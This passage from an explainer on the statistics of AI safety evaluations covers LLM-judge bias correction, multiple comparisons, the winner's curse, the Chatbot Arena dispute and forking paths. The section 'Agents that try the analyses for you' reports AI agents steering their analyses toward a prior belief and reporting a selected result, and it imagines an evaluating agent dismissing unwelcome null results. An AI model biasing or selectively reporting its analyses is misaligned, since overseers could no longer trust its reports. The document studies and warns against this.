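Arawjo used a correction called prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It combines a judge's scores on many items with human labels on a random subset. The method can correct for a biased judge because the labelled subset provides an estimate of the judge's average bias.

Suppose a judge produced the lab's verdicts on A and B. For each request $i$, let $g_i$ be the judge's difference: 1 if only A fails, −1 if only B fails and 0 otherwise. Let $d_i$ be the same difference according to people. The lab then takes four steps.

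1. It averages $g_i$ over all 300 requests, which gives 15/300, or 5 points in B's favour.
2. It draws 60 requests at random, and people grade both models' answers to each, 120 answers in all.
3. It averages the human-minus-judge gap, $d_i - g_i$, over those 60 requests.
4. It adds this average to the 5 points.

Suppose the 60 labelled requests come out like this:

| Graded by | Only A fails | Only B fails | Difference |
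|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 6 | 2 | 6.7 points |
| People | 5 | 3 | 3.3 points |

On two requests where the judge had failed only A, people found that B had failed too. They also found one failure by A and one by B among requests where the judge had passed both. The average gap is −3.3 points, so the corrected difference is 5 − 3.3 = 1.7 points.

The human labels alone would give 3.3 points. The corrected figure is lower because it uses the judge's scores to adjust for a random draw that happened to favour B. The judge's difference was 6.7 points on these 60 requests but 5 on the full set. Over many random draws, the judge's average on the subset equals its average on the full set, so the adjustment averages to zero and the estimate is unbiased however biased the judge is.

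The standard error has two parts:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{300} + \mathrm{Var}(d-g)\left(\frac{1}{60}-\frac{1}{300}\right)}$$

The first part is the sampling error that would remain if people labelled all 300 requests. The second part comes from labelling only 60 of them, and it shrinks as the judge agrees more closely with people. With variances of 0.132 and 0.066, the standard error is 3.6 points and the 95% interval runs from −5.4 to 8.8 points. The human labels alone give an interval of −5.9 to 12.5 points. The original interval of 1 to 9 points was narrower only because it was calculated as if the judge made no mistakes.

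A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight $w$. The estimate becomes the human average on the subset plus $w$ times the difference between the judge's averages on the full set and on the subset. With $w = 1$ this is the plain method, and with $w = 0$ it is the human average alone. The best weight is $\mathrm{Cov}(d,g)/\mathrm{Var}(g)$. Here that is 0.76, which gives an estimate of 2.1 points with a standard error of 3.5.

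Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive how much the judge can help in a paired comparison. With $n$ labelled items out of $N$, the result is as precise as this many human labels alone:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,(1-n/N)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and judge *differences*, which can be much lower or higher than the correlation between human and judge scores for either model alone. In the example $\rho$ is 0.75, so the 60 human labels combined with the judge's scores give about the same precision as 109 human labels would on their own.

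Another approach is to estimate the judge's error rates and use them to correct the measured failure rate. In the earlier example, dividing each measured rate by the judge's catch rate gives the true 15% in both cases (13.5% / 0.90 and 9% / 0.60). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. These rates are hard to estimate precisely from a small set. Sixty labelled answers from a model that fails 15% of the time contain about nine failures, and if the judge caught five of them, its catch rate could be anywhere from 27% to 81%.

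### What the correction assumes

The labelled requests must be a random sample of the full set. In the example with catch rates of 90% and 60%, all the failures that the judge marked are real, and the ones it missed are among the answers it passed. Checking only the marked failures would therefore find no errors and would seem to confirm that B is safer. A lab may sample some kinds of answer more heavily, but it then has to weight the results to account for each request's chance of selection.

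The judge must also be independent of the labelled answers. If the lab reads the judge's disagreements with the labels and rewrites the grading prompt to fix them, the judge will be more accurate on those 60 requests than on the other 240, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo therefore recommends tuning the judge on separate data.

The method treats the human labels as the truth, so it can't correct for careless human grading or a vague definition of failure. Its standard error also assumes that the requests are independent. If the 300 requests are different phrasings of 30 behaviours, the lab needs the clustered standard error here too.

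If a judge agrees with people on every labelled request, the estimated gap between them is zero, with no uncertainty, as if the judge were perfect. But 60 requests without a disagreement are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 5%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per model to the labelled set, with one judge error in each direction, so that the interval allows for some error.

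### How many labels to collect

With very few human labels, PPI++ can give a less accurate estimate than the human labels alone. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, tested it on over 50,000 prompts and answers for which people had recorded whether the model refused. They repeatedly drew small labelled samples and estimated how often each language model refused. Compared with using only human labels, PPI++ cut the average error by about 30% for some models but raised it by up to 20% for others.

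PPI++ can fail because the lab has to estimate the weight from the same few labels. Eyre and Madras suspect that this estimate is least stable when the judge gives nearly every answer the same verdict, as it usually does for a model that rarely fails. Shrinking the weight towards zero fixed most of the problem. In the cases where PPI++ had failed, it brought errors to about 10% below those of human labels alone.

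Arawjo advises at least 30 labels per model and sets 15 as an absolute minimum. Thirty is too few for a safety comparison like the lab's. If the models differ on 13% of requests, they would differ on about four of 30 labelled requests, and changing one label would move the estimate by more than 3 points.

The table gives the minimum detectable difference for several labelling plans, using the variances from the example and a weight of 1.

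| Requests labelled, out of 300 | Human labels alone | Labels plus judge |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18.6 points | 13.7 points |
| 60 | 13.1 points | 10.2 points |
| 150 | 8.3 points | 7.2 points |
| 300 | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |

For a final comparison between two models on 300 requests, it is usually better to have people grade all 600 answers, which takes about 20 hours at two minutes each. No correction to the judge's scores can do better than human labels on every item. Prediction-powered inference helps when the judge can score far more items than people can. With 3,000 judged requests, of which people label 300, the minimum detectable difference falls to about 4.3 points.

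Human labelling alone is also better when the judge is poor. Arawjo's rule of thumb is to use a judge when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about one and a half labels without the judge, and not to use one when $\rho^2$ is below 0.2. The possible savings are limited for very safe models. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. To save more than half the labels on a model that is safe on 95% of items, the judge must therefore grade more than 95% of the model's answers correctly.

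### Grading the two models fairly

Human graders should not know which model wrote an answer or how the automated grader scored it. The lab can remove model names, shuffle the answers and have a second person grade some of them independently. Blinding is only partial, since a grader may soon recognize a model's cautious style. Written rules that define harmful content regardless of tone make graders less likely to be swayed by tone.

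The lab needs labels for both models' answers to the same requests. A judge validated on A's answers may fail on B's, particularly if the new training changed how B writes. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit based on 6,642 human-verified labels, criticizes existing validation methods for ignoring differences in style between models. With labels for both models, the lab can compare the judge's error rates on each and use the paired correction.

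Before comparing the models, the lab should fix the judge's model version, grading prompt, settings and treatment of unclear answers. Changing any of these after seeing the results adds another way to reach a favourable conclusion. Shaik and colleagues found that their small models' rankings changed substantially depending on how they scored answers that the judge called ambiguous. The lab should also save the verdicts so that it can repeat the analysis exactly, because setting the judge's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical verdicts, as Tamba (2026) found in *Necessary but Not Sufficient* with the safety-testing software of Japan's AI Safety Institute.

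A quick way to test a judge before choosing it is to add a disclaimer or an apology to answers that people have already graded and count how many of the judge's verdicts change. *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library by Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND, generates reliability tests for judges automatically. Such testing matters more when the judge's verdicts are also used to pick the best of 40 variants, because the variant with the lowest measured failure rate may be the one whose failures the judge most often misses.

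## How trying many variants and analyses inflates the result

The tests so far treated A and B as the only two models the lab had trained, but the lab picked B from 40 variants. To see how much of B's lead this selection alone could produce, suppose that none of the 40 variants is safer than A, that the judge makes no mistakes and that the requests are independent.

Testing many variants makes a false finding more likely, because every variant is another chance to get a significant result. It also inflates the best variant's score, because the variant with the fewest failures was probably lucky on the requests tested.

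### The chance of at least one false finding

A test at the 0.05 threshold has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing when two models are equally safe. If the 40 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be

$$1 - 0.95^{40} = 0.87$$

Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate. The lab should expect two false findings on average (40 × 0.05).

The 87% includes variants that look significantly *worse* than A. Each test has a 2.5% chance of a false improvement, so the chance of at least one false improvement among 40 tests is 64%. With 39 discordant requests in every comparison, the stricter exact McNemar test lowers the 87% to 62% and the 64% to 38%.

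The lab's tests aren't independent, because every variant is compared with the same model A on the same 300 requests. If A happened to do badly on those requests, all 40 variants look better. When the differences correlate at 0.5, the chance of at least one false finding falls from 87% to about 57%. The average number of false findings is still two, so when any occur, there tend to be more of them. A lab that sees eight variants beat A significantly may take this as strong support for the new training, when A doing badly by chance could explain all eight.

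### How good the best of 40 looks

If A and B are equally safe and disagree on 13% of requests, the measured difference varies around zero with a standard error of √(0.13/300), or 2.08 percentage points. Suppose this holds for all 40 variants. Dividing each difference by 2.08 points gives 40 draws from a standard normal distribution, and the lab keeps the largest.

The chance that all $n$ draws fall below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one draw does. Differentiating gives the distribution of the largest draw, and its average is

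$$E[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. For $n = 40$ the integral is 2.16. The best of 40 useless variants will therefore appear about 2.16 × 2.08 = 4.5 points safer than A, which is 13 or 14 fewer failures. (A common shortcut, $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, gives 2.72 instead of 2.16 and would put the figure at 5.7 points. It is an upper bound, and a loose one for a few dozen variants.)

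Correlation reduces this. With a correlation of $\rho$, each difference has a part that all the variants share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every variant equally, so picking the best variant can't exploit it. Only the variant's own part counts, and its standard error is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$:

$$\text{expected lead of the winner} = 2.16 \times 2.08 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

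At a correlation of 0.5, a natural starting point, this is 3.2 points. If the 41 models all have equally variable scores and every pair is equally similar, A's variation supplies half the variance of each difference, so any two differences correlate at exactly 0.5. The five checkpoints from one training run probably resemble each other more closely than this assumes, which would lower the 3.2-point figure further.

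| Variants tried | Chance of a false finding, independent tests | Winner's expected lead, independent | Winner's expected lead, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 2.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 40% | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 64% | 3.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 40 | 87% | 4.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 99% | 5.2 points | 3.7 points |

The winner's expected lead grows quickly over the first few variants and slowly after that. A larger evaluation set reduces this lead but doesn't change the chance of a false finding. With 3,000 requests, the expected lead would shrink from 4.5 to 1.4 points, but the chance would still be 87%.

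B's observed lead over A is 5 points. For one variant chosen in advance, the chance of a lead at least that large without any true improvement is about 1.2%, half the two-sided p-value of 0.024. For the best of 40 variants, the chance is about 38% if the differences are independent and about 17% if they correlate at 0.5. B may well be safer than A, but a lead this large would appear fairly often even if none of the variants were a true improvement.

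### The winner's curse when some variants really are better

The overstatement of a winner's score is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most. It occurs whenever someone picks the top score and then reports it, even without a significance test. This differs from the exaggeration described earlier for weak tests, which comes from reporting only significant results.

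It also doesn't require all the variants to be useless. Suppose the variants' true improvements over A follow a bell curve around zero with a spread of $\tau$ points, and the measurement error is $\sigma$ = 2.08 points. The measured differences then have a spread of $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and on average a share $\sigma^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the winner's lead is luck. For 40 independent variants this gives:

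| True spread between variants | Winner's expected measured lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.5 points | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 point | 5.0 points | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 2 points | 6.2 points | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 points | 9.7 points | 7.7 | 2.1 |

Searching through variants is worthwhile because the winner is better than the average variant whenever the variants differ at all. But its score on the set used to pick it is a poor guide to how much better it is. The lab would expect to see a 5-point advantage for B if the variants truly differed by about a point, and in that case B's real advantage would be about 1 point.

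The table assumes that the new training makes no difference on average. The other 39 scores can help check this. If the 40 variants average 4 points better than A, most of B's lead existed before the lab picked the best one. If they average the same as A, B's lead comes entirely from being the best of the group. Picking a winner doesn't affect this average, but luck in A's own score does.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

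A 2025 dispute about Chatbot Arena depended on this distinction between luck and real differences. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. A 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some developers tested many unreleased variants on the site under assumed names and then published only the one they preferred. The researchers, several of them from the AI company Cohere, collected a sample of the site's match-ups between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

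They also tested how much a developer could gain from noise alone by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the gap between the two copies to ordinary statistical noise because their confidence intervals overlap. This is correct, since with intervals of roughly ±21 points, a 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because noise is what causes the winner's curse. A developer that entered one model twice and kept the higher score would gain about 6 points on average without improving the model.

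LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. The May 2025 version of the paper gave two incompatible summaries of its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and a gain of about 50 points from 20. The abstract of the final version, for the NeurIPS conference, gives neither figure. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ in true quality, which the researchers had assumed. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that finding a truly better model is part of a benchmark's job and shouldn't count as bias. In the terms of the table above, the simulation counted the winner's whole lead as inflation, including the part due to better quality.

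The organisers' own simulation of identical variants found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The expected-maximum formula gives a similar figure. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 independent scores should be about 14 points too high. Both figures are far below 50 or 100 points, but four models had fallen within a range of 17 points.

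LMArena also points out that the bias fades as new votes come in, since the lucky votes become a smaller part of the total. With a fixed safety set, the bias doesn't fade because no new data comes in. The lab chose B using the same requests that produced its 30 failures, so that count will stay biased until the lab tests B on different requests.

The organisers first replied that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that the developer can release whichever variant scored highest. He wanted to know how many variants each developer had tried and how the others had scored. LMArena has since partly addressed this by announcing that, when a developer tests more than 10 variants in parallel, it will label the winner's score "provisional" until the released model has 2,000 new votes.

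### Forking paths

A lab that trains one variant and runs one test can still inflate its result by choosing the test after seeing the data. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) summarises their argument that it can make even a single test's p-value invalid.

A p-value assumes that the lab would have run the same analysis whatever the results looked like. Suppose instead that a lab sees no overall difference between two models, reads through the results and notices that the new model does better on requests hidden in longer scenarios. The lab finds this plausible because the new training data contained many such scenarios. It runs one paired test on those requests and gets a p-value of 0.03.

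If the improvement had shown up on direct requests, the lab would have found an equally sensible reason to test those. With equal numbers of three request types, two equally safe models would differ significantly on at least one type or on the full set about 16% of the time. The lab ran only one test and didn't mean to cheat, but its real chance of a false alarm was about three times the 5% it intended.

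Safety comparisons offer many choices of this kind:

| Choice | Reasonable options | How the results can steer it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | the last one, or the one with the best score on another test | the lab prefers a checkpoint where failures happened to dip |
| Prompt | with or without the deployed system prompt, at low or high temperature | the lab calls the less flattering setting unrealistic |
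| Judge | several models and grading instructions, and several rules for unclear answers | the lab trusts the judge that agrees with its expectations |
| Exclusions | duplicate requests, garbled requests, empty answers | the lab looks for faulty items only among the new model's failures |
| Subset | all requests, only the most severe, only one type | the lab reports the category with the clearest improvement |
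| Stopping time | a fixed number of requests, or more if the result is unclear | the lab stops when the p-value drops below 0.05 |

Excluding just a few items can badly distort a result. Suppose the lab reads the 12 requests on which only B failed and finds that three were badly worded, which is a good reason to drop them. Some of the 27 requests on which only A failed were probably badly worded too. If the lab doesn't check those, the split changes from 27–12 to 27–9, and the exact McNemar p-value falls from 0.024 to 0.004.

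If a lab runs its requests in batches of 60, tests after each batch for up to five batches, and stops at the first significant result, its chance of a false finding is about 14% instead of 5%. Adding requests after an unclear result has the same effect, even though it feels more rigorous, if the lab would have stopped after a clear one.

Two system prompts, three judges, three rules for unclear answers, two sets of exclusions and four subsets combine to give 144 possible analyses of a single variant, or 5,760 for all 40. Most of these give similar answers, so they inflate the result far less than 5,760 independent tests would. But reasonable analyses of the same data can still diverge widely. Balaji and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which 29 teams used the same data to examine whether football referees give more red cards to players of colour. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly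 lower odds of a red card) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds).

### Choosing among automated labels

The choice of judge changes the data before any statistical analysis begins. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this choice in the social sciences, where researchers use language models to label texts, for example by political stance, and then test hypotheses on the labels. Safety evaluations with an LLM judge also draw conclusions from labels that a model assigns.

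Researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies and had 18 language models repeat the labelling with several wordings of the instructions, producing 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 realistic hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels. They use the term *LLM hacking* for any wrong conclusion that results from how a researcher set up the language model, intentional or not.

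A researcher who wanted a particular result could almost always find a combination of model and wording that produced it. When the human labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination produced one for 94.4% of hypotheses. When they did show an effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one produced a significant effect in the opposite direction in 68.3%.

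Honest researchers who picked one reasonable set-up also often reached the wrong conclusion, for about 31% of hypotheses with the strongest models and about half with the smallest. They missed real effects more often than they reported false ones. The error rate was highest, at close to 70%, when the p-value was near 0.05, as it roughly is in the comparison of A and B.

That last figure partly reflects how the study defines an error. The study treats the conclusion from the human labels as the truth, so a result with a p-value of 0.06 counts as no effect and one of 0.04 as a real effect. A second group of human labellers would reverse many such conclusions too. The 94.4% also depends on being free to choose among 18 models, while a safety lab usually considers only a few judges.

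Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in error risk. No style of prompt reliably protected researchers from error, but having several to choose from made it easier to get any result they wanted. A lab therefore gains little accuracy by repeatedly rewording its judge's prompt.

Baumann and colleagues also found that the risk did not correlate with how well human labellers agreed with each other. Clear definitions of harm are useful, but a lab still needs to choose its judge beforehand. Errors from choosing a judge add to those from choosing an analysis, since a lab can do both.

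### Agents that try the analyses for you

The effort of running analyses used to limit how many an analyst would try, but AI agents have largely removed that limit. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) measured what agents do when they have a prior opinion and are free to explore.

The experiment used four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health, each with a public dataset. Each question had two short descriptions of analysts with opposite beliefs, and each description was given to 20 agents. The agents were told to analyse the data rigorously, but were not told to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 10 statistical models in each of 10 rounds, then picked one of its 100 analyses to report.

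On immigration, the agents' reported effects differed by belief in the expected direction. The gap was 72% as large as one an earlier study found between human research teams with opposing views who analysed the same data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship, the gap was smaller, at 0.008 instead of 0.020, but it could only have come from the agents' choices.

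The records of each run show that agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Over the next nine rounds, their results diverged because the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next. One agent took a negative estimate as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. Another saw essentially the same estimate, attributed it to differences between countries, and adjusted for them. The final choice of which analysis to report widened the gap further.

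An agent that compares safety interventions could easily behave this way. If its instructions describe the new training as promising, it may blame an early null result on the judge or the items, but accept an early positive result as final.

Each analysis was defensible by itself, and the bias lay in which one the agent chose, so reading the finished reports wouldn't reliably expose it. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 analyses. Groups of three human experts reviewed 40 of them, and 78% passed by majority vote, although the experts agreed only moderately.

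One agent's run of 100 analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that price, a lab that had saved its models' answers and the judges' verdicts could try all 5,760 analyses counted earlier for about $97. Several agents working in parallel could finish within an hour.

Software can also log every analysis that agents try, which makes the search visible. Miao and colleagues use such logs to calculate an *m-value*, the chance that another defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value is instead calculated by fixing the analysis and considering what other data could have been drawn.

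The m-value was below 0.05 for 13.5% of the human teams' immigration results, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked defensible analyses at random. Miao and colleagues consider this a sign of selective reporting. It could also reflect sound methods that the agents missed, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods absent from the agents' set. For a lab, the range of results across the logged analyses is probably more useful than the m-value. If B beats A in 140 of the 144 analyses, the choice of analysis hardly matters, but if B wins in only 60, the choice explains most of the result.

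### Which way the bias points

Picking the best of many *defences* makes a model look safer than it is. This happens when the lab compares failure rates to choose among its 40 variants, or among filters or system prompts. The error is dangerous because the lab will release the winner and rely on its score.

Picking the strongest of many *attacks*, by contrast, overstates the danger of that attack. Suppose a tester tries 40 jailbreak templates on model A, each on 300 requests, and every template has a true success rate of 15%. If their errors are independent, the highest measured success rate will be about 19.5%. The same applies to tests of dangerous abilities, in which evaluators try many prompts and tools to draw out a model's best performance and report the highest score.

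Overestimating risk is usually better than underestimating it, though it can delay a release or lead to a filter that blocks harmless requests. The highest measured rate is also closer to what matters in use, because real attackers can look for the strongest attack too. Some findings need no statistics, because a single success is enough to show that the model can do something harmful. If one attempt in a thousand gets working instructions for a weapon, the model can provide them.

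Reporting the strongest attack on a model errs on the side of caution, but that caution is easily lost when comparing two models. Suppose a tester picks the attack template that worked best on model A, then runs it on model B, which is equally safe. A's attack success rate is inflated because the tester chose the template for its success on A, while B's is inflated much less. If the two models' scores correlate at 0.42, as they do in the lab's results, B will look about 2.6 points safer than A. The tester should search for the strongest attack on each model separately and with equal effort, since a model tested with 40 attacks will look worse than an equally safe one tested with five.

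A failed search for attacks is even weaker evidence. An evaluator who finds nothing after 40 attempts has learned little about whether an attacker would succeed with 4,000, so the concern here is making too few attempts rather than too many.

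## Correcting for the variants that were tried

If the lab had trained only models A and B, the p-value of 0.024 would be reasonable evidence that B is safer. But B is the best of 40 variants, so the lab needs both a stricter test of whether B is safer than A and a lower estimate of how much safer it is. Even if B passes the stricter test, the lab still needs the lower estimate, because luck usually accounts for part of a winner's score.

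### Which comparisons to count together

A correction for multiple comparisons limits false findings within a *family*, the group of comparisons it covers. The family should include every comparison that could have led to the same claim. The lab would have announced an improvement for whichever variant looked best, so all 40 comparisons with A belong in the family, including the 39 that the lab will never publish.

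The lab isn't claiming a full ranking of the 41 models, which would involve 820 comparisons. Kotawala makes the same distinction for leaderboards. A table of ten models has 9 comparisons between neighbours and 45 between all pairs, and the publisher should declare which set it means to test before looking at any p-values.

If the lab would report a success on either the safety test or the refusal test on harmless requests, the family has 80 comparisons. If B has to pass both tests before release, the refusal test adds no comparisons, because a second requirement can't make a false claim of improvement more likely. Variants that the lab dropped after seeing their results on the first 50 of the 300 requests still count toward the family, but variants it dropped because of their results on other prompts don't.

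The lab can also avoid the need for a correction by deciding in advance to compare A with the average of the 40 variants, since this is only one comparison. If the variants' leads over A have a correlation of 0.5, the average lead has a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 for a single variant. This tests whether the new training helps in general, but provides little information about B in particular.

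### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 40 comparisons the threshold is 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125, far below B's p-value of 0.024. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, because that rate can't exceed the sum of the separate chances of a false finding, 40 × 0.00125. This limit holds however similar the variants are.

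To pass, B would have to win the 39 discordant requests by 30 to 9 instead of 27 to 12, a lead over A of 7 points instead of 5. The matching interval for the difference extends 3.23 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, from −1.7 to 11.7 points.

The stricter threshold also lowers the power of the test. At 300 requests, the minimum detectable difference rises from 5.8 to about 8.5 points. To detect a true difference of 5 points with 80% power, the lab would need about 840 requests instead of 400. Kotawala found the same 2.11-fold increase in required sample size for a family of 40 leaderboard comparisons, where the correction raised the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14.

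Holm's method (1979) gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and always finds at least as many differences. The lab sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 / 40, the next with 0.05 / 39, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Once the lab has rejected one hypothesis of no difference, only 39 remain that could produce a false finding, so the next threshold can be slightly looser. The only reason to prefer Bonferroni is that its confidence intervals are simpler to calculate.

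Holm helps most when several variants have strong results. It doesn't help B if 0.024 is the smallest of the 40 p-values, because the procedure then stops at the first step.

### Benjamini-Hochberg

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a looser standard in 1995. Their procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of findings that are false (counted as zero when there are no findings). The lab sorts its $m$ p-values and compares the $k$-th smallest with $0.05 \times k/m$. It then finds the largest $k$ whose p-value is at or below its threshold and accepts that result and every one with a smaller p-value.

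Suppose a lab compares five filters with no filter:

| Filter | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni accepts filter 1, Holm accepts filters 1 and 2, and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts filters 1 through 4. Filter 3 misses its own threshold but passes under Benjamini-Hochberg because filter 4 meets its threshold.

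This procedure suits screening, because a lab that wants a shortlist for further testing can tolerate a few useless variants on it. It is less suited to choosing a single variant for release, because an average error rate of 5% over the list doesn't guarantee a 5% error rate for the top item. It also doesn't change the result in the lab's case. If 0.024 is the smallest p-value, B could pass only if at least 20 of the 40 variants had p-values of 0.05 or less. If exactly 20 did, all 20 would need p-values of 0.025 or less.

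Correlation between tests matters more here than it does for Bonferroni. The guarantee covers independent tests and tests with certain kinds of positive dependence. Comparisons with a shared baseline roughly meet the second condition. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli's version allows any kind of dependence but divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/40, or about 4.3. Even when the guarantee holds, it describes an average over many repetitions, and false findings tend to occur together when comparisons share a baseline.

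### Using the correlation between variants

The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case, in which the variants' false findings never coincide. Variants from the same lab, tested on the same items against the same baseline, are far from that case. Arawjo lists Bonferroni among the familiar corrections that people apply to AI evaluations even though comparisons on shared items are strongly dependent.

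The Romano-Wolf procedure, which Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf published in 2005, measures this dependence from the data:

1. For each variant, the lab divides the lead over A by its standard error.
2. It draws 300 requests at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and keeps the results of all 41 models on each request together.
3. It recalculates the 40 leads and subtracts the ones it originally observed, so that the new values vary around zero, as they would if no variant differed from A.
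4. It divides them by their standard errors and records the largest, ignoring the sign.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 thousands of times. The value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed becomes the threshold.
6. It accepts every variant above the threshold, removes those variants and repeats the procedure for the rest, until no more pass.

If two checkpoints are nearly identical, their scores rise and fall together in every resample, so including the second hardly raises the maximum. Like Holm's procedure, this one controls the family-wise error rate, but only approximately, because it uses resampled data in place of new data. The approximation is least accurate when variants have few discordant items.

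By the normal approximation, a correlation of 0.5 between the leads lowers the threshold from 3.23 to 3.08 standard errors. This raises the p-value threshold from 0.00125 to 0.0021 and reduces the minimum detectable difference only from 8.5 to 8.2 points. At a correlation of 0.9, the p-value threshold would be about 0.01. B fails at both correlations, so the lab can't attribute B's failure to an overly strict correction.

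### Estimating the winner's luck by resampling

These procedures test which variants differ from A but don't change the 5-point estimate. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same item-level results to estimate how much of a winner's score comes from selection.

Their method draws $m$ items at random from the $N$ in the set, with repeats, and ranks all the models on that smaller sample. It takes the model that comes first and subtracts its score on the full set from its score in the sample. The difference is positive on average, because the sample's winner tends to be a model that was lucky in the draw. Over $R$ draws, the estimated inflation is

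$$\hat b = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} \times \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(\text{winner's score in draw } r - \text{its score on the full set}\big)$$

Smaller samples are noisier, so the square root scales the result back to the full number of items. Xu and colleagues set $m$ to $N^{0.9}$, which for 300 requests means drawing 169 and multiplying the result by 0.75.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw a full-size sample of 300, but it underestimates the inflation because it treats the gaps between the observed scores as real. Suppose 40 variants are equally safe and B leads by luck. Because of that lead, B often wins again in a full-size resample without further luck. In a smaller resample, the noise is larger relative to B's lead, so the other variants win more often, as they would on new data.

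Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 public benchmarks, none of them a safety test. The estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. The table shows five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (user requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 points |
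| SWE-bench Multilingual (software) | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 points |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 points |
| LiveBench (following instructions) | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 points |

The number of tasks explains only part of this range. A pooled LiveBench score over 318 tasks had an estimated inflation of 0.12 points, compared with 1.50 points for the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual. The LiveBench figure was lower because one model clearly led the pooled ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, developers set 13 new records in 2025. Xu and colleagues found that seven of these records beat the previous best by less than 0.90 points, the amount that luck probably added to the current leaders' scores.

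To check the method, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark in half, using one half to pick the winner and the other to measure its score again. The correction reduced the winner's average error across the 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. Some benchmarks had larger errors even after the correction. The winner's score was still 3.2 points too high on LiveBench instruction following and was 1.6 points too low on Tau2 Airline.

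They also ran a simulation in which they knew the models' true scores. The correction reduced the average inflation in the winner's score from 1.41 to 0.21 points. But it reduced the typical size of the error only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because it doesn't remove ordinary chance error.

The method can also correct too much. In an example with two models and 500 tasks, a true gap of 10 points meant that luck almost never decided which model scored higher. The real inflation was 0.008 points, but the method subtracted 0.18. When the true gap was half a point, the method worked well, reducing the inflation from 1.23 points to 0.22.

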